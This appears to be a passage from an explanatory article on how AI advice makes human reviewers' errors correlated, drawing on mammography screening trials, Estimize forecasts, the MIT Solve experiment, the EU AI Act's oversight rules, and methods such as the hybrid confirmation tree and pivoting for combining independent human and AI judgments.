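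Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, with 44% less reading work. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. In each group, 1.5% of women had a false positive.

These are impressive results for the screening programme as a whole, but they can't show how the AI affected the correlation between two readers' errors. Most women in the AI group had only one reader, so there was no pair to compare. The trial also simultaneously changed how many people read a scan and what they saw. When the AI underrates a cancer, the scan loses its second reader, and the first may also be reassured because they know that a scan with only one reader scored below 10.

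Better evidence comes from *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and include those that the AI and every reader missed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, a difference that was not statistically significant. If AI support had caused many new shared misses, the number should have risen. But the count is a net figure, so AI support could still have caused some shared misses while preventing more misses of another kind. The count also includes tumours that nobody could have seen at the time of screening.

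AI systems and radiologists seem to find some of the same cancers hard to detect. In a retrospective test of the kind of AI used in MASAI, the newer of two versions gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. Part of this difference is because some interval cancers weren't yet visible. But Eisemann and colleagues cite evidence that AI detects 20–40% of the interval cancers that radiologists missed but are visible in hindsight. AI and radiologists therefore miss only some of the same cancers, which is why AI can add so much to screening.

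To measure shared error, a screening programme would have to randomly assign whether neither, one or both readers see the AI's output, record each reader's verdict before either learns the other's, and then wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, kept radiologists from seeing the AI's results. That study therefore at least preserved verdicts made without AI help.

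### Forecasters who see the consensus

Outcomes arrive much sooner in financial forecasting. On Estimize, a website founded in 2011, anyone can forecast a company's earnings per share for the coming quarter. Contributors include professional analysts, students and people in other industries. Until late 2015, users could open a page showing everyone's forecasts and the current average, or consensus, before making their own.

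In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) first compared, for each earnings report, the average forecast of users who had chosen to open the page with the average of those who hadn't. The users who hadn't opened it produced the more accurate average 59% of the time, although their individual forecasts were usually worse. Users may have opened the page only when they knew little about the company, so Da and Huang then arranged an experiment with Estimize.

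In a 2015 experiment on Estimize, a site that collects earnings forecasts, researchers randomly selected companies and users and hid other people's forecasts from those users. They then matched each of these "blind" forecasts with one made within 24 hours by a different user who could see the full page, including other people's forecasts. The full-page forecasts were more accurate on average by about a fifth of a cent per share, a small but not trivial difference given a typical error of three cents. They were also more alike, with an 11% smaller standard deviation. Yet for 62 of the 103 earnings reports, the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the actual earnings than the average of the full-page forecasts.

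The averaging formula predicts this pattern, and here it appeared among people with a real interest in being right. The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Da and Huang give a probability below 0.0001 for a result like 62 out of 103 if the two methods were equally good, but a plain sign test gives about 0.02.

After making a blind forecast, users could see the full page and revise their answer. In a pilot with 13 companies, the average of the first forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. The differences were often tiny. For Apple, the averages were off by 7.44 and 7.45 cents. Da and Huang tested each company's result by leaving out one forecaster at a time. This checks whether the result depended on a single person, but not whether it would hold at other companies.

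Persuaded by Da and Huang's experiment, Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts in November 2015 until users had made their own. It also told users that a forecast less accurate than their peers' could still improve the consensus. Estimize's consensus had beaten that of Wall Street analysts 57% of the time before the experiment, and it did so 64% of the time for the same companies after the change. Other changes may have contributed, but the improvement is consistent with the experiment's findings.

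### How far the Estimize result carries over to AI

Like the averages shown to the Zurich students, the Estimize consensus contained only what the crowd already believed, whereas an AI can add outside information. Throughout the experiment, Estimize also showed all forecasters, including the blind ones, an outside source, the Wall Street consensus. Da and Huang therefore found that removing the crowd's consensus improved the average while another common source remained. They didn't test removing the Wall Street consensus, which resembles an AI recommendation more than the crowd's consensus does.

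Hiding the forecasts seemed to help less when there were more of them. After Estimize hid them, its success rate against Wall Street rose by about nine percentage points for earnings reports with up to ten forecasts, but by only about four for those with more than 30, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. A consensus of many forecasts is already fairly accurate, so people who follow it do less harm. The bank's case differs because adding reviewers doesn't reduce the AI's error.

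Da and Huang also ranked Estimize users by how often others looked at their forecasts, and found that people gave more weight to the visible consensus when it included forecasts from highly ranked users. When those users raised the consensus while the company's share price was falling, the final consensus tended to be less accurate. A user's rank was unrelated to the accuracy of their past forecasts. An AI whose verdict appears at the top of every file is prominent in the same way, regardless of how accurate it has been.

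### Screening proposals with and without an explanation

Many organisations now use language models to sort applications before people read them. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested this practice with MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for projects with a social purpose. Seventy-two people connected with MIT Solve and 156 volunteer screeners judged 48 real proposals for improving access to health care, passing or failing each one against a checklist of factual and subjective criteria.

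Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and that recommendation with a written reason.

Screeners were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they had AI advice. Seeing the AI's written reasons made them 12 percentage points more likely to follow a recommendation to fail a proposal on a matter of opinion, but made no difference when the grounds were factual. People with a connection to MIT Solve were affected as much as the others.

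That pattern makes sense, because a screener can check whether a proposal has a working prototype but has nothing to check a claim like "lacks originality" against. Screeners who clicked more when the AI recommended failing a proposal on factual grounds were also more likely to overrule the AI, which supports the idea that checking helps. But people who already disagreed may have clicked more to justify themselves, so the clicks didn't necessarily cause the disagreement.

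The team's account of whether the advice improved decisions has changed. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports in its abstract, based on 3,002 decisions from the experiment, that both kinds of advice improved screening compared with no advice, and that reasons added no further benefit. A 2026 version, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. In that version, the reasons led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In both versions, written reasons made people more likely to follow the AI without improving their decisions. In a separate experiment, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM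 Explanations*, similarly found that written explanations somewhat raised reliance but barely changed accuracy.

The experts' verdicts are a reasonable standard, but they are still opinions, since nobody knows which of the 48 projects would have succeeded. The 2025 abstract mentions signs that the AI's reasons led screeners to reject promising but unconventional proposals, and the four experts might also misjudge proposals of that kind.

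Lane and colleagues studied individual decisions, although organisations often combine several screeners' votes. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the experiment, reports that screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time when they saw its advice and 54% when they didn't. If those rates applied equally to every proposal, the majority of a nine-person panel would match the AI's verdict 60% of the time without seeing its advice and 95% of the time after seeing it, so paying for nine screeners who had seen the advice would provide little check on the AI.

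The records could support a better estimate than this, because each proposal received about 60 judgments across the three conditions. That estimate would still be rough, since there were only 48 proposals.

Shared mistakes are especially hard to notice in this kind of screening. Reviewers at the next stage look again at a weak proposal that passes, but a strong one that fails leaves the competition, so nobody finds out that rejecting it was a mistake. At the bank, however, staff soon learn of needless rejections because software developers complain.

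### When disagreeing with the AI is a legal risk

Reviewers may follow an AI even when they doubt it, because disagreement leaves a record. Suppose the AI flags a scan, a radiologist decides nothing is wrong, and the patient turns out to be seriously ill. A lawyer can then show the court the warning the radiologist dismissed. Accepting a false alarm would probably lead to unnecessary tests, which are much less likely to end in a lawsuit.

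In a 2026 experiment, mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had first read the scan without the AI's flag. Nearly 75% blamed the radiologist who read the scan only once, with the flag already in view, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards. The case was invented, and real juries hear from lawyers and expert witnesses, but the gap is large enough that radiologists have good reason to care about it.

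Blame can shift a reviewer's threshold for rejecting a change without altering what they believe about it. Suppose one of the bank's reviewers would get 75 units of blame for approving a flawed change that the AI had flagged, and 10 for rejecting a sound one. To minimize expected blame, she should reject a flagged change whenever she thinks the chance of a flaw is above about 12%. If recording her own view first cuts the 75 to 53, the threshold rises to about 16%. A reviewer who puts the chance at 14% would reject the change in the first case and approve it in the second.

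Every member of the panel faces the same incentive, so their judgments all shift in the same direction and voting can't cancel the shift. This can happen even if no reviewer trusts the AI, as long as they expect other people to judge them by whether they followed it. Fear of liability could produce herding even among sceptics, and training them to be more sceptical would not help.

The incentive is weaker when the AI gives an all-clear. A reviewer who finds a flaw that the AI missed risks little by reporting it. But if something goes wrong later, a reviewer who didn't look hard can point to the AI's "approve" and to eight colleagues who also approved. Liability can therefore encourage commission errors after a warning while doing little to deter omission errors after an all-clear.

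Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's recommendation may be easier to introduce if it protects them from blame. In the laboratory, judging first made only a modest difference to final answers, and the people who did it often liked the AI less. A radiologist who expects to defend her decision in court has a personal reason to accept the extra step, and the hospital gets a record of unaided judgments. But a lawyer could also use that record against someone who was right at first and then changed their answer to match the AI's.

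Organisations can reduce the pressure to agree with the AI. A bank, for example, could promise not to discipline staff for overruling the AI if they give a written reason, and could review wrong approvals that followed the AI's advice as closely as wrong approvals that went against it. It would also have to ask for written reasons for agreeing with the AI.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls "automation bias".

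Awareness of automation bias is a limited safeguard, since explaining automation errors to Skitka's participants reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. The duty also concerns each overseer's own attitude to the system, and nine people who are all aware of the bias can still make the same mistake because they saw the same AI recommendation.

Article 14 comes closer to the problem of shared error in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a security camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

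Two officers who look at the same proposed match in different rooms have probably verified it separately in the legal sense. The Act's preamble says it may be enough for the system to log each verification automatically, and that one of the two people may be the system's operator. The officers' judgments are still not independent, because both start from the system's claim that the two photographs show the same person and are asked to confirm it.

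The two officers also share a difficulty unrelated to deference. A face recognition system searches a large database for the closest match, so when it is wrong, it tends to return someone who looks very much like the person in the photograph, and both officers find the two people hard to tell apart.

If each officer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm 9% of them. If half of the false matches are close lookalikes, and each officer confirms 55% of those and 5% of the rest, each officer's overall rate is still 30%, but both will confirm about 15%. The second check still cuts the number of false matches that get through by about half, but the phrase "separately verified" might lead people to expect a larger reduction.

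An agency could make the checks more independent by showing the second officer several similar faces and asking which, if any, matches the photograph, without revealing the system's choice. This would remove the influence of the system's verdict, but the resemblance between the faces could still influence the officer. The agency could also include pairs of photographs known to show different people and measure how often its officers confirm them as matches.

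The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed all these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies also publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so the copies' choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. It also asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage independent thinking, partly because Claude talks with so many people.

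OpenAI's Model Spec treats influence mainly as a matter of intent. It prohibits the company's models from steering users to serve the model's own agenda, and it bars their use for large-scale manipulation. A model breaks neither rule if it makes an honest mistake about a software change and recommends that nine reviewers approve the change.

Anthropic's point about copies means that the bank could not get three independent advisers by asking the same model three times.

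The instruction to encourage independent thinking is harder to follow in the bank's situation. In a conversation, a model can set out the evidence on both sides, say how uncertain it is and ask what the user thinks. The bank's software requests a one-word answer and copies it onto nine screens. The model may have no information about whether its answer will go to a panel or whether the reviewers will see it before they vote. The bank decides both, regardless of how the model is instructed.

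## Combining human and AI judgments after keeping them independent

An organisation that collects unaided judgments from reviewers can add the AI's verdict afterwards under a fixed rule, so that the AI affects the result once instead of through every reviewer. How well this works depends on how often people and the AI are wrong on the same cases and how much weight the rule gives the AI.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

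Berger and colleagues call their two-person procedure the *hybrid confirmation tree*. At the bank, a reviewer and the AI would judge each software change separately, and the bank would accept any answer they agreed on. If they disagreed, a second person who hadn't seen the AI's verdict would break the tie.

The AI's verdict therefore stands unless two people independently reject it. If each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is:

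pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

The three terms cover the cases where the reviewer and the AI are both right, where only the reviewer is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. For the bank, with p = 0.70 and q = 0.85, they add up to an accuracy of 84.7%. The reviewer and the AI disagree on 36% of items, so the bank needs 1.36 people per item on average. With the hit rate of 34% and false alarm rate of 20% used earlier, a single reviewer who sees the AI's advice is right 76.6% of the time.

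### Ten datasets, recombined

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrests. The researchers simulated the tree's use. For each case, they took the answers people had given without advice, formed every possible pair of people, and worked out what the tree would have decided. They compared the results with the answers of people who had seen the AI's advice.

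The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. According to the main text, 22% to 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker, but the figure for expert colonoscopists in the supplement is 20%.

The gain came from the third of cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

| When they disagreed | Share of all cases | Advised person ended up right | Tiebreaker was right |
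|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

In a hundred cases, the AI would be right in 21 of the disagreements and wrong in 13. Advised people would answer correctly in about 7 of the 21 and about 10 of the 13, while tiebreakers would do so in about 15 and about 6. Overall, the tree gains three or four correct answers, roughly in line with the pooled figure.

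People who received advice mostly kept the answer they already had, whether it was right or wrong. Their sensitivity to the quality of the advice (d′) works out to only about 0.4, whereas the bank's reviewers in the earlier example had a d′ of 1.7 for telling flawed changes from sound ones.

The 34% may be slightly too low. In four of the datasets, advised people did not record a first answer, so Berger and colleagues estimated how many changed their minds by comparing them with an unaided group. They set the rate to zero where everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual physicians who were initially wrong corrected themselves with AI help in 35% to 47% of cases. Even at 47%, advised people would get only about 10 of the 21 cases right, fewer than the tiebreakers' 15.

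### When the AI is wrong

The tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people who received the AI's advice in cases where the AI was wrong, which is where independence might seem most valuable. It was 10.4 points more accurate than they were when the AI was right.

One reason is that people and the AI tend to fail on the same cases. Tiebreakers, who never saw the AI's answer, were right 71% of the time when the AI was right but only 47% of the time when it was wrong. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, the two rates would have been the same. Keeping judgments separate prevents the AI from influencing people, but both can still get a case wrong because it is hard.

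The tree would be at a disadvantage on these cases even if the cases the AI gets wrong were no harder for people, because two people must both be right to overrule the AI. At the bank, both would be right on 49% of the AI's mistakes if everyone's errors are independent. A single advised reviewer is right on 56% of them, because people who start with the right answer usually keep it after seeing the AI's advice. A tiebreaker would have to be right more than 80% of the time for the tree to match the advised reviewer.

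Some of the AI's mistakes never reach a tiebreaker. The AI was wrong in about 23 of every 100 cases. The first person disagreed with it in 13 of those 23 and made the same mistake in the other 10, where the tree would have accepted their shared answer.

The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the tree's gains outweighed its losses. If the two accuracy gaps stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, the tree would break even with an AI that was right about 53% of the time. The gaps would probably change, though, since people may respond differently to a less accurate AI. An organisation should also consider how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a hundred cases, the tree gives about eight more right answers when the AI is right and three fewer when it is wrong, so it would do more harm than good if the errors it added were three times as harmful as those it prevented.

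### Independence or extra labour?

The comparison is between one advised person and a procedure that can call on two people, so a fairer test would also allow a second advised person. Suppose the bank shows its reviewers the AI's verdict and, whenever a reviewer rejects it, asks another advised reviewer to decide. The table compares this procedure with the tree, assuming that reviewers' own errors are independent and that advised reviewers have the same hit and false alarm rates as before.

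| Procedure | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Overall | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advised reviewer | 80% | 56% | 76.6% | 1 |
| Confirmation tree | 91% | 49% | 84.7% | 1.36 |
| Advised reviewer with advised tiebreaker | 96% | 31% | 86.4% | 1.25 |

In this model, advice with a tiebreaker is slightly more accurate than the tree and a little cheaper. Much of the tree's advantage over a single advised person may therefore come from the extra person rather than from independence. Independence does help correct the AI's mistakes, since the tree corrects 49% of them and the pair of advised reviewers only 31%. Berger and colleagues did not test such a pair, but their data could provide a first estimate.

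The tiebreaker's skill matters too. Berger and colleagues sorted people into low, middle and high performers in datasets where the same people judged with and without advice. For low performers, the tree beat advice by 17 points when a high performer broke the tie, but did one point worse than advice when another low performer did. A bank with a few excellent reviewers could therefore save them for disputed changes.

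Recombining old answers also doesn't show how people would behave if the tree were in use. The people who served as tiebreakers did not know they were settling a dispute. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might read the file more carefully. The first reviewer might be less careful, knowing that an AI was checking the same change.

Advice with explanations did not do much better against the tree. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with 16 versions of explained advice and found it more accurate in 11, but three of those 11 showed people highlighted words or similar examples without the AI's verdict, so they weren't really tests of advice. The tree lost in three versions, all on a task where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right only 51% of the time without help. When people were told that the AI was right 87% of the time, advice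 beat the tree by six points, because a tiebreaker who is nearly guessing can't make good use of an accurate AI.

### When the AI is better than its reviewers

At the bank, the tree is right on 84.7% of items and the AI alone on 85%. Letting two reviewers overrule the AI when they agree raises accuracy only if their shared answer is more likely to be right than the AI's. When two reviewers who are each right 70% of the time agree, the odds that they are right are 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1, compared with 5.7 to 1 for the AI. If each reviewer were right 75% of the time, the odds would rise to 9 to 1, and the tree would be right on about 88% of items.

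*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares the procedure with the AI alone and with a majority of three unaided people. Across six datasets, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than the human majority and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, even where the AI was only slightly better than the average person.

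Replacing one of three human voters with an AI helps most when the AI makes different mistakes from the people. In five of the six datasets, people's answers were more correlated with one another's than with the AI's. Berger and colleagues show that when people tend to make the same errors and the AI shares few of them, a majority vote of two people and the AI can be more accurate than a majority vote of three people, even if the AI is somewhat less accurate than a person.

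When an AI is much more accurate than people, adding their judgments to its own lowers accuracy. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest to predict which start-ups would raise more money. The best human results were right in three out of five comparisons, and the best language model in nearly four out of five. Combining human and AI judgments was less accurate than using the AI alone. This is because even when two people of that skill agreed, they would be right only about 69% of the time if their errors were independent, which is still less often than the AI.

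An organisation may still want human approval for legal or ethical reasons, and the tree provides it because at least one person approves every decision. The organisation can also adjust the AI to favour one kind of mistake. If the bank fears missed flaws more than needless rejections, for example, it can set the AI to flag changes on weaker evidence. A flagged change passes only if two people approve it, so the bank gets more scrutiny without changing how its reviewers judge.

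### Correcting an average after people have seen the advice

If forecasters or risk assessors have already seen the AI's number, the organisation can try to correct their average. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes a method called *pivoting*, which corrects for the excess weight that such an average gives the AI's number. It also allows for individuals who give the AI too much or too little weight. The organiser records everyone's forecast before and after they see the AI's, then moves the later average towards or away from the earlier one.

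The averaging formula gives a simple version of the correction:

corrected average = initial average + k × (advised average − initial average)

Here k is the best weight for the group to give the AI divided by the weight people gave it. In the earlier example with equal variances, each reviewer gave the AI a weight of 0.5, but the best weight for the group was 0.1, so k is 0.2. If the reviewers' scores averaged 40 before they saw the AI's score of 80, the advised average is 60 and the corrected average is 44. Over many items, the correction lowers the squared error from 27.8 to 10.0.

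When people give a very good AI too little weight, the correction moves the average toward the AI's estimate instead. If the AI's error variance is only 9, the best weight for the group to give it is 0.55. Reviewers who gave it 0.3 would move their average from 40 to 52. The correction would then move it to 62 and reduce the squared error from 6.3 to 5.0.

To apply this, the bank needs to know the weight reviewers gave the AI and the best weight to give it. It can calculate the first from how far the average moved. The second depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the reviewers, which may be unknown. But if reviewers choose the weight w that is best for each of them individually, the bank can infer the AI's relative accuracy from w, and the best weight for a group of n is w/(w + n(1 − w)). With w = 0.5 and nine reviewers, the best weight is 0.1.

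Real forecasters may not choose their weights so well. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw an AI's recommendation and then revised. Their fitted weight on the AI was 0.65 for an "enterprise AI" and 0.55 for a "personal AI". When they saw both recommendations, the weight on their own first forecast was only 0.35. If the bank's reviewers used a weight of 0.65 when 0.5 was best for them, their average would have a squared error of 43.6. The bank would wrongly take the 0.65 as a sign of a better AI and apply a group weight of 0.17. Even this mistaken correction would reduce the squared error to 10.6.

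A bank that has the reviewers' initial scores and the AI's number could also combine them directly, without showing the reviewers the AI's number. The advised scores are worth collecting only if they add information, such as a reviewer's realisation that the AI has misread the file. In the fixed-weight example, they add only a clue to the AI's accuracy.

*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* reports three laboratory experiments. Its corrected average was at least as accurate as the advised crowd, the unassisted crowd and the AI alone, and often more accurate. These results are encouraging, but laboratory forecasters may respond to an AI more predictably than professionals who have worked with one for months.

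Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, reversed the roles and showed human forecasts to language models. Seeing the median human forecast improved the accuracy of GPT-4 and Claude 2 by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. Both models are now old, but the result suggests that combining two sources by a fixed rule can work better than letting one source decide how far to follow the other.

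Organisations that never recorded what people thought before seeing the AI's number can instead ask each person for a score and a guess at their colleagues' average score. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes estimating the truth as three times the average score minus twice the average guess. The idea is that shared information influences people's guesses about their colleagues even more than it influences their own scores, so the difference between the average guess and the average score shows which way to correct the average score.

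Suppose the right score is 50, the AI's is 80, and the reviewers' own views average 50. If they give the AI half the weight, their scores average 65. Each reviewer expects colleagues to have averaged the AI's 80 with their own views, and the reviewer's best guess at those views is the reviewer's own final score. The reviewers' guesses at their colleagues' scores therefore average 72.5, halfway between 65 and 80. The method takes three times 65 minus twice 72.5, which is 50. With these weights, it removes the AI's number completely, including any useful information in it. The correction is this exact only if reviewers can guess well how much their colleagues follow the AI.

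### How many votes the AI should get

The bank could also collect nine unaided votes and add the AI's verdict as extra votes. In theory, each vote should be weighted in proportion to the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. Those odds are 7 to 3 for a reviewer and 17 to 3 for the AI, so the AI should get about two votes. The combined majority is then right on 93.8% of items, compared with 90.1% for the nine reviewers alone and 93.1% for the selective reviewers who saw the AI's advice. On the items the AI gets wrong, the combined majority is right 73% of the time, compared with 64% for the selective reviewers' majority.

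Two votes is the right number only if the reviewers' errors are independent. The last column below uses the earlier example, where a quarter of items were hard for everyone.

| Votes given to the AI | Independent errors | A quarter of items hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 91.6% | 84.8% |
| 6 | 87.9% | 85.7% |

When reviewers share blind spots, nine of them provide less evidence than nine independent reviewers would, so the AI's verdict should get more weight. The wrong weight hurts accuracy. On hard items, giving the AI two votes is less accurate than letting reviewers see its verdict and copy it half the time, which scored 84.8%. The bank therefore can't work out the weight from individual accuracy alone.

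Learned weighting uses past cases to set how much each judgment counts. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and image-recognition systems classify 4,800 images, some of them very noisy. People also rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the systems gave a probability for every possible label. The researchers used images with known answers to fit a statistical model of how reliable each source was, how its confidence related to its accuracy, and how strongly the sources' judgments were correlated. They then used the model to combine pairs of judgments on new images.

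The model can use two judges' confidence to resolve a disagreement between them without a tiebreaker. A person paired with a system was generally more accurate than two people or two systems, although pairing a person with a weak system could be less accurate than pairing two people. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a system and about 0.7 between two people.

These correlations describe confidence in image labels. If the errors in the bank's risk scores had the same correlations, averaging one reviewer's score with that of an equally accurate colleague would reduce the error variance by 15%, compared with 30% for an equally accurate AI.

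Learned weighting also works on problems with many possible answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, by Zöller and colleagues (2025), combined diagnoses from physicians and language models on more than 2,000 written medical cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians, individual models, and groups of only physicians or only models. Mixed groups also did better on bias in *Wisdom from Diversity*, by Abels and Lenaerts, where locally weighted averages reduced biases to non-significant levels in mixed groups but only partly reduced them in groups of language models.

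As with any measurement of shared error, it is hard to get enough cases on which the AI was wrong. A hundred resolved software changes would include only about 15 such cases. The weights may also become outdated when the bank replaces its AI or its reviewers gain experience.

### What each procedure requires

| Procedure | Judgments to collect | Extra reviewers | Past cases with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
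| Confirmation tree | One unaided judgment and the AI's verdict | A tiebreaker in 20–49% of cases | None, but the AI should be about as accurate as a reviewer or better |
| Correcting an advised average | A score before and after seeing the AI's | None | None, if reviewers weigh the AI fairly sensibly |
| Neutral pivoting | A score and a guess at colleagues' average | None | None |
| Learned weighting | Unaided judgments, preferably with confidence | None | Enough to include many of the AI's mistakes |

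For a bank that now uses nine reviewers, the confirmation tree would cut the reviews needed for a thousand changes from 9,000 to about 1,360. But if the reviewers' errors were independent, combining nine unaided votes with the AI's would be right 93.8% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the tree. If a quarter of the items are hard, giving the AI six votes alongside the nine reviewers reaches only 85.7%, so the bank might be paying for thousands of reviews that add little. The benefit of the extra reviews depends on how much the reviewers' errors overlap.

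A bank without past data could start with the tree and keep the unaided judgments for learning weights later. But the tree uses a tiebreaker only when the first reviewer and the AI disagree, so the bank would learn little about the mistakes they share. To find those mistakes, it could send a random sample of agreed cases to another reviewer who doesn't know the earlier answers. If the first reviewer and the AI agree on 640 of a thousand changes, checking one in twenty of those would take 32 extra reviews. If their errors were independent, about 7% of the agreed answers would be wrong. After a year of these checks, the bank would know whether the true figure is much higher.
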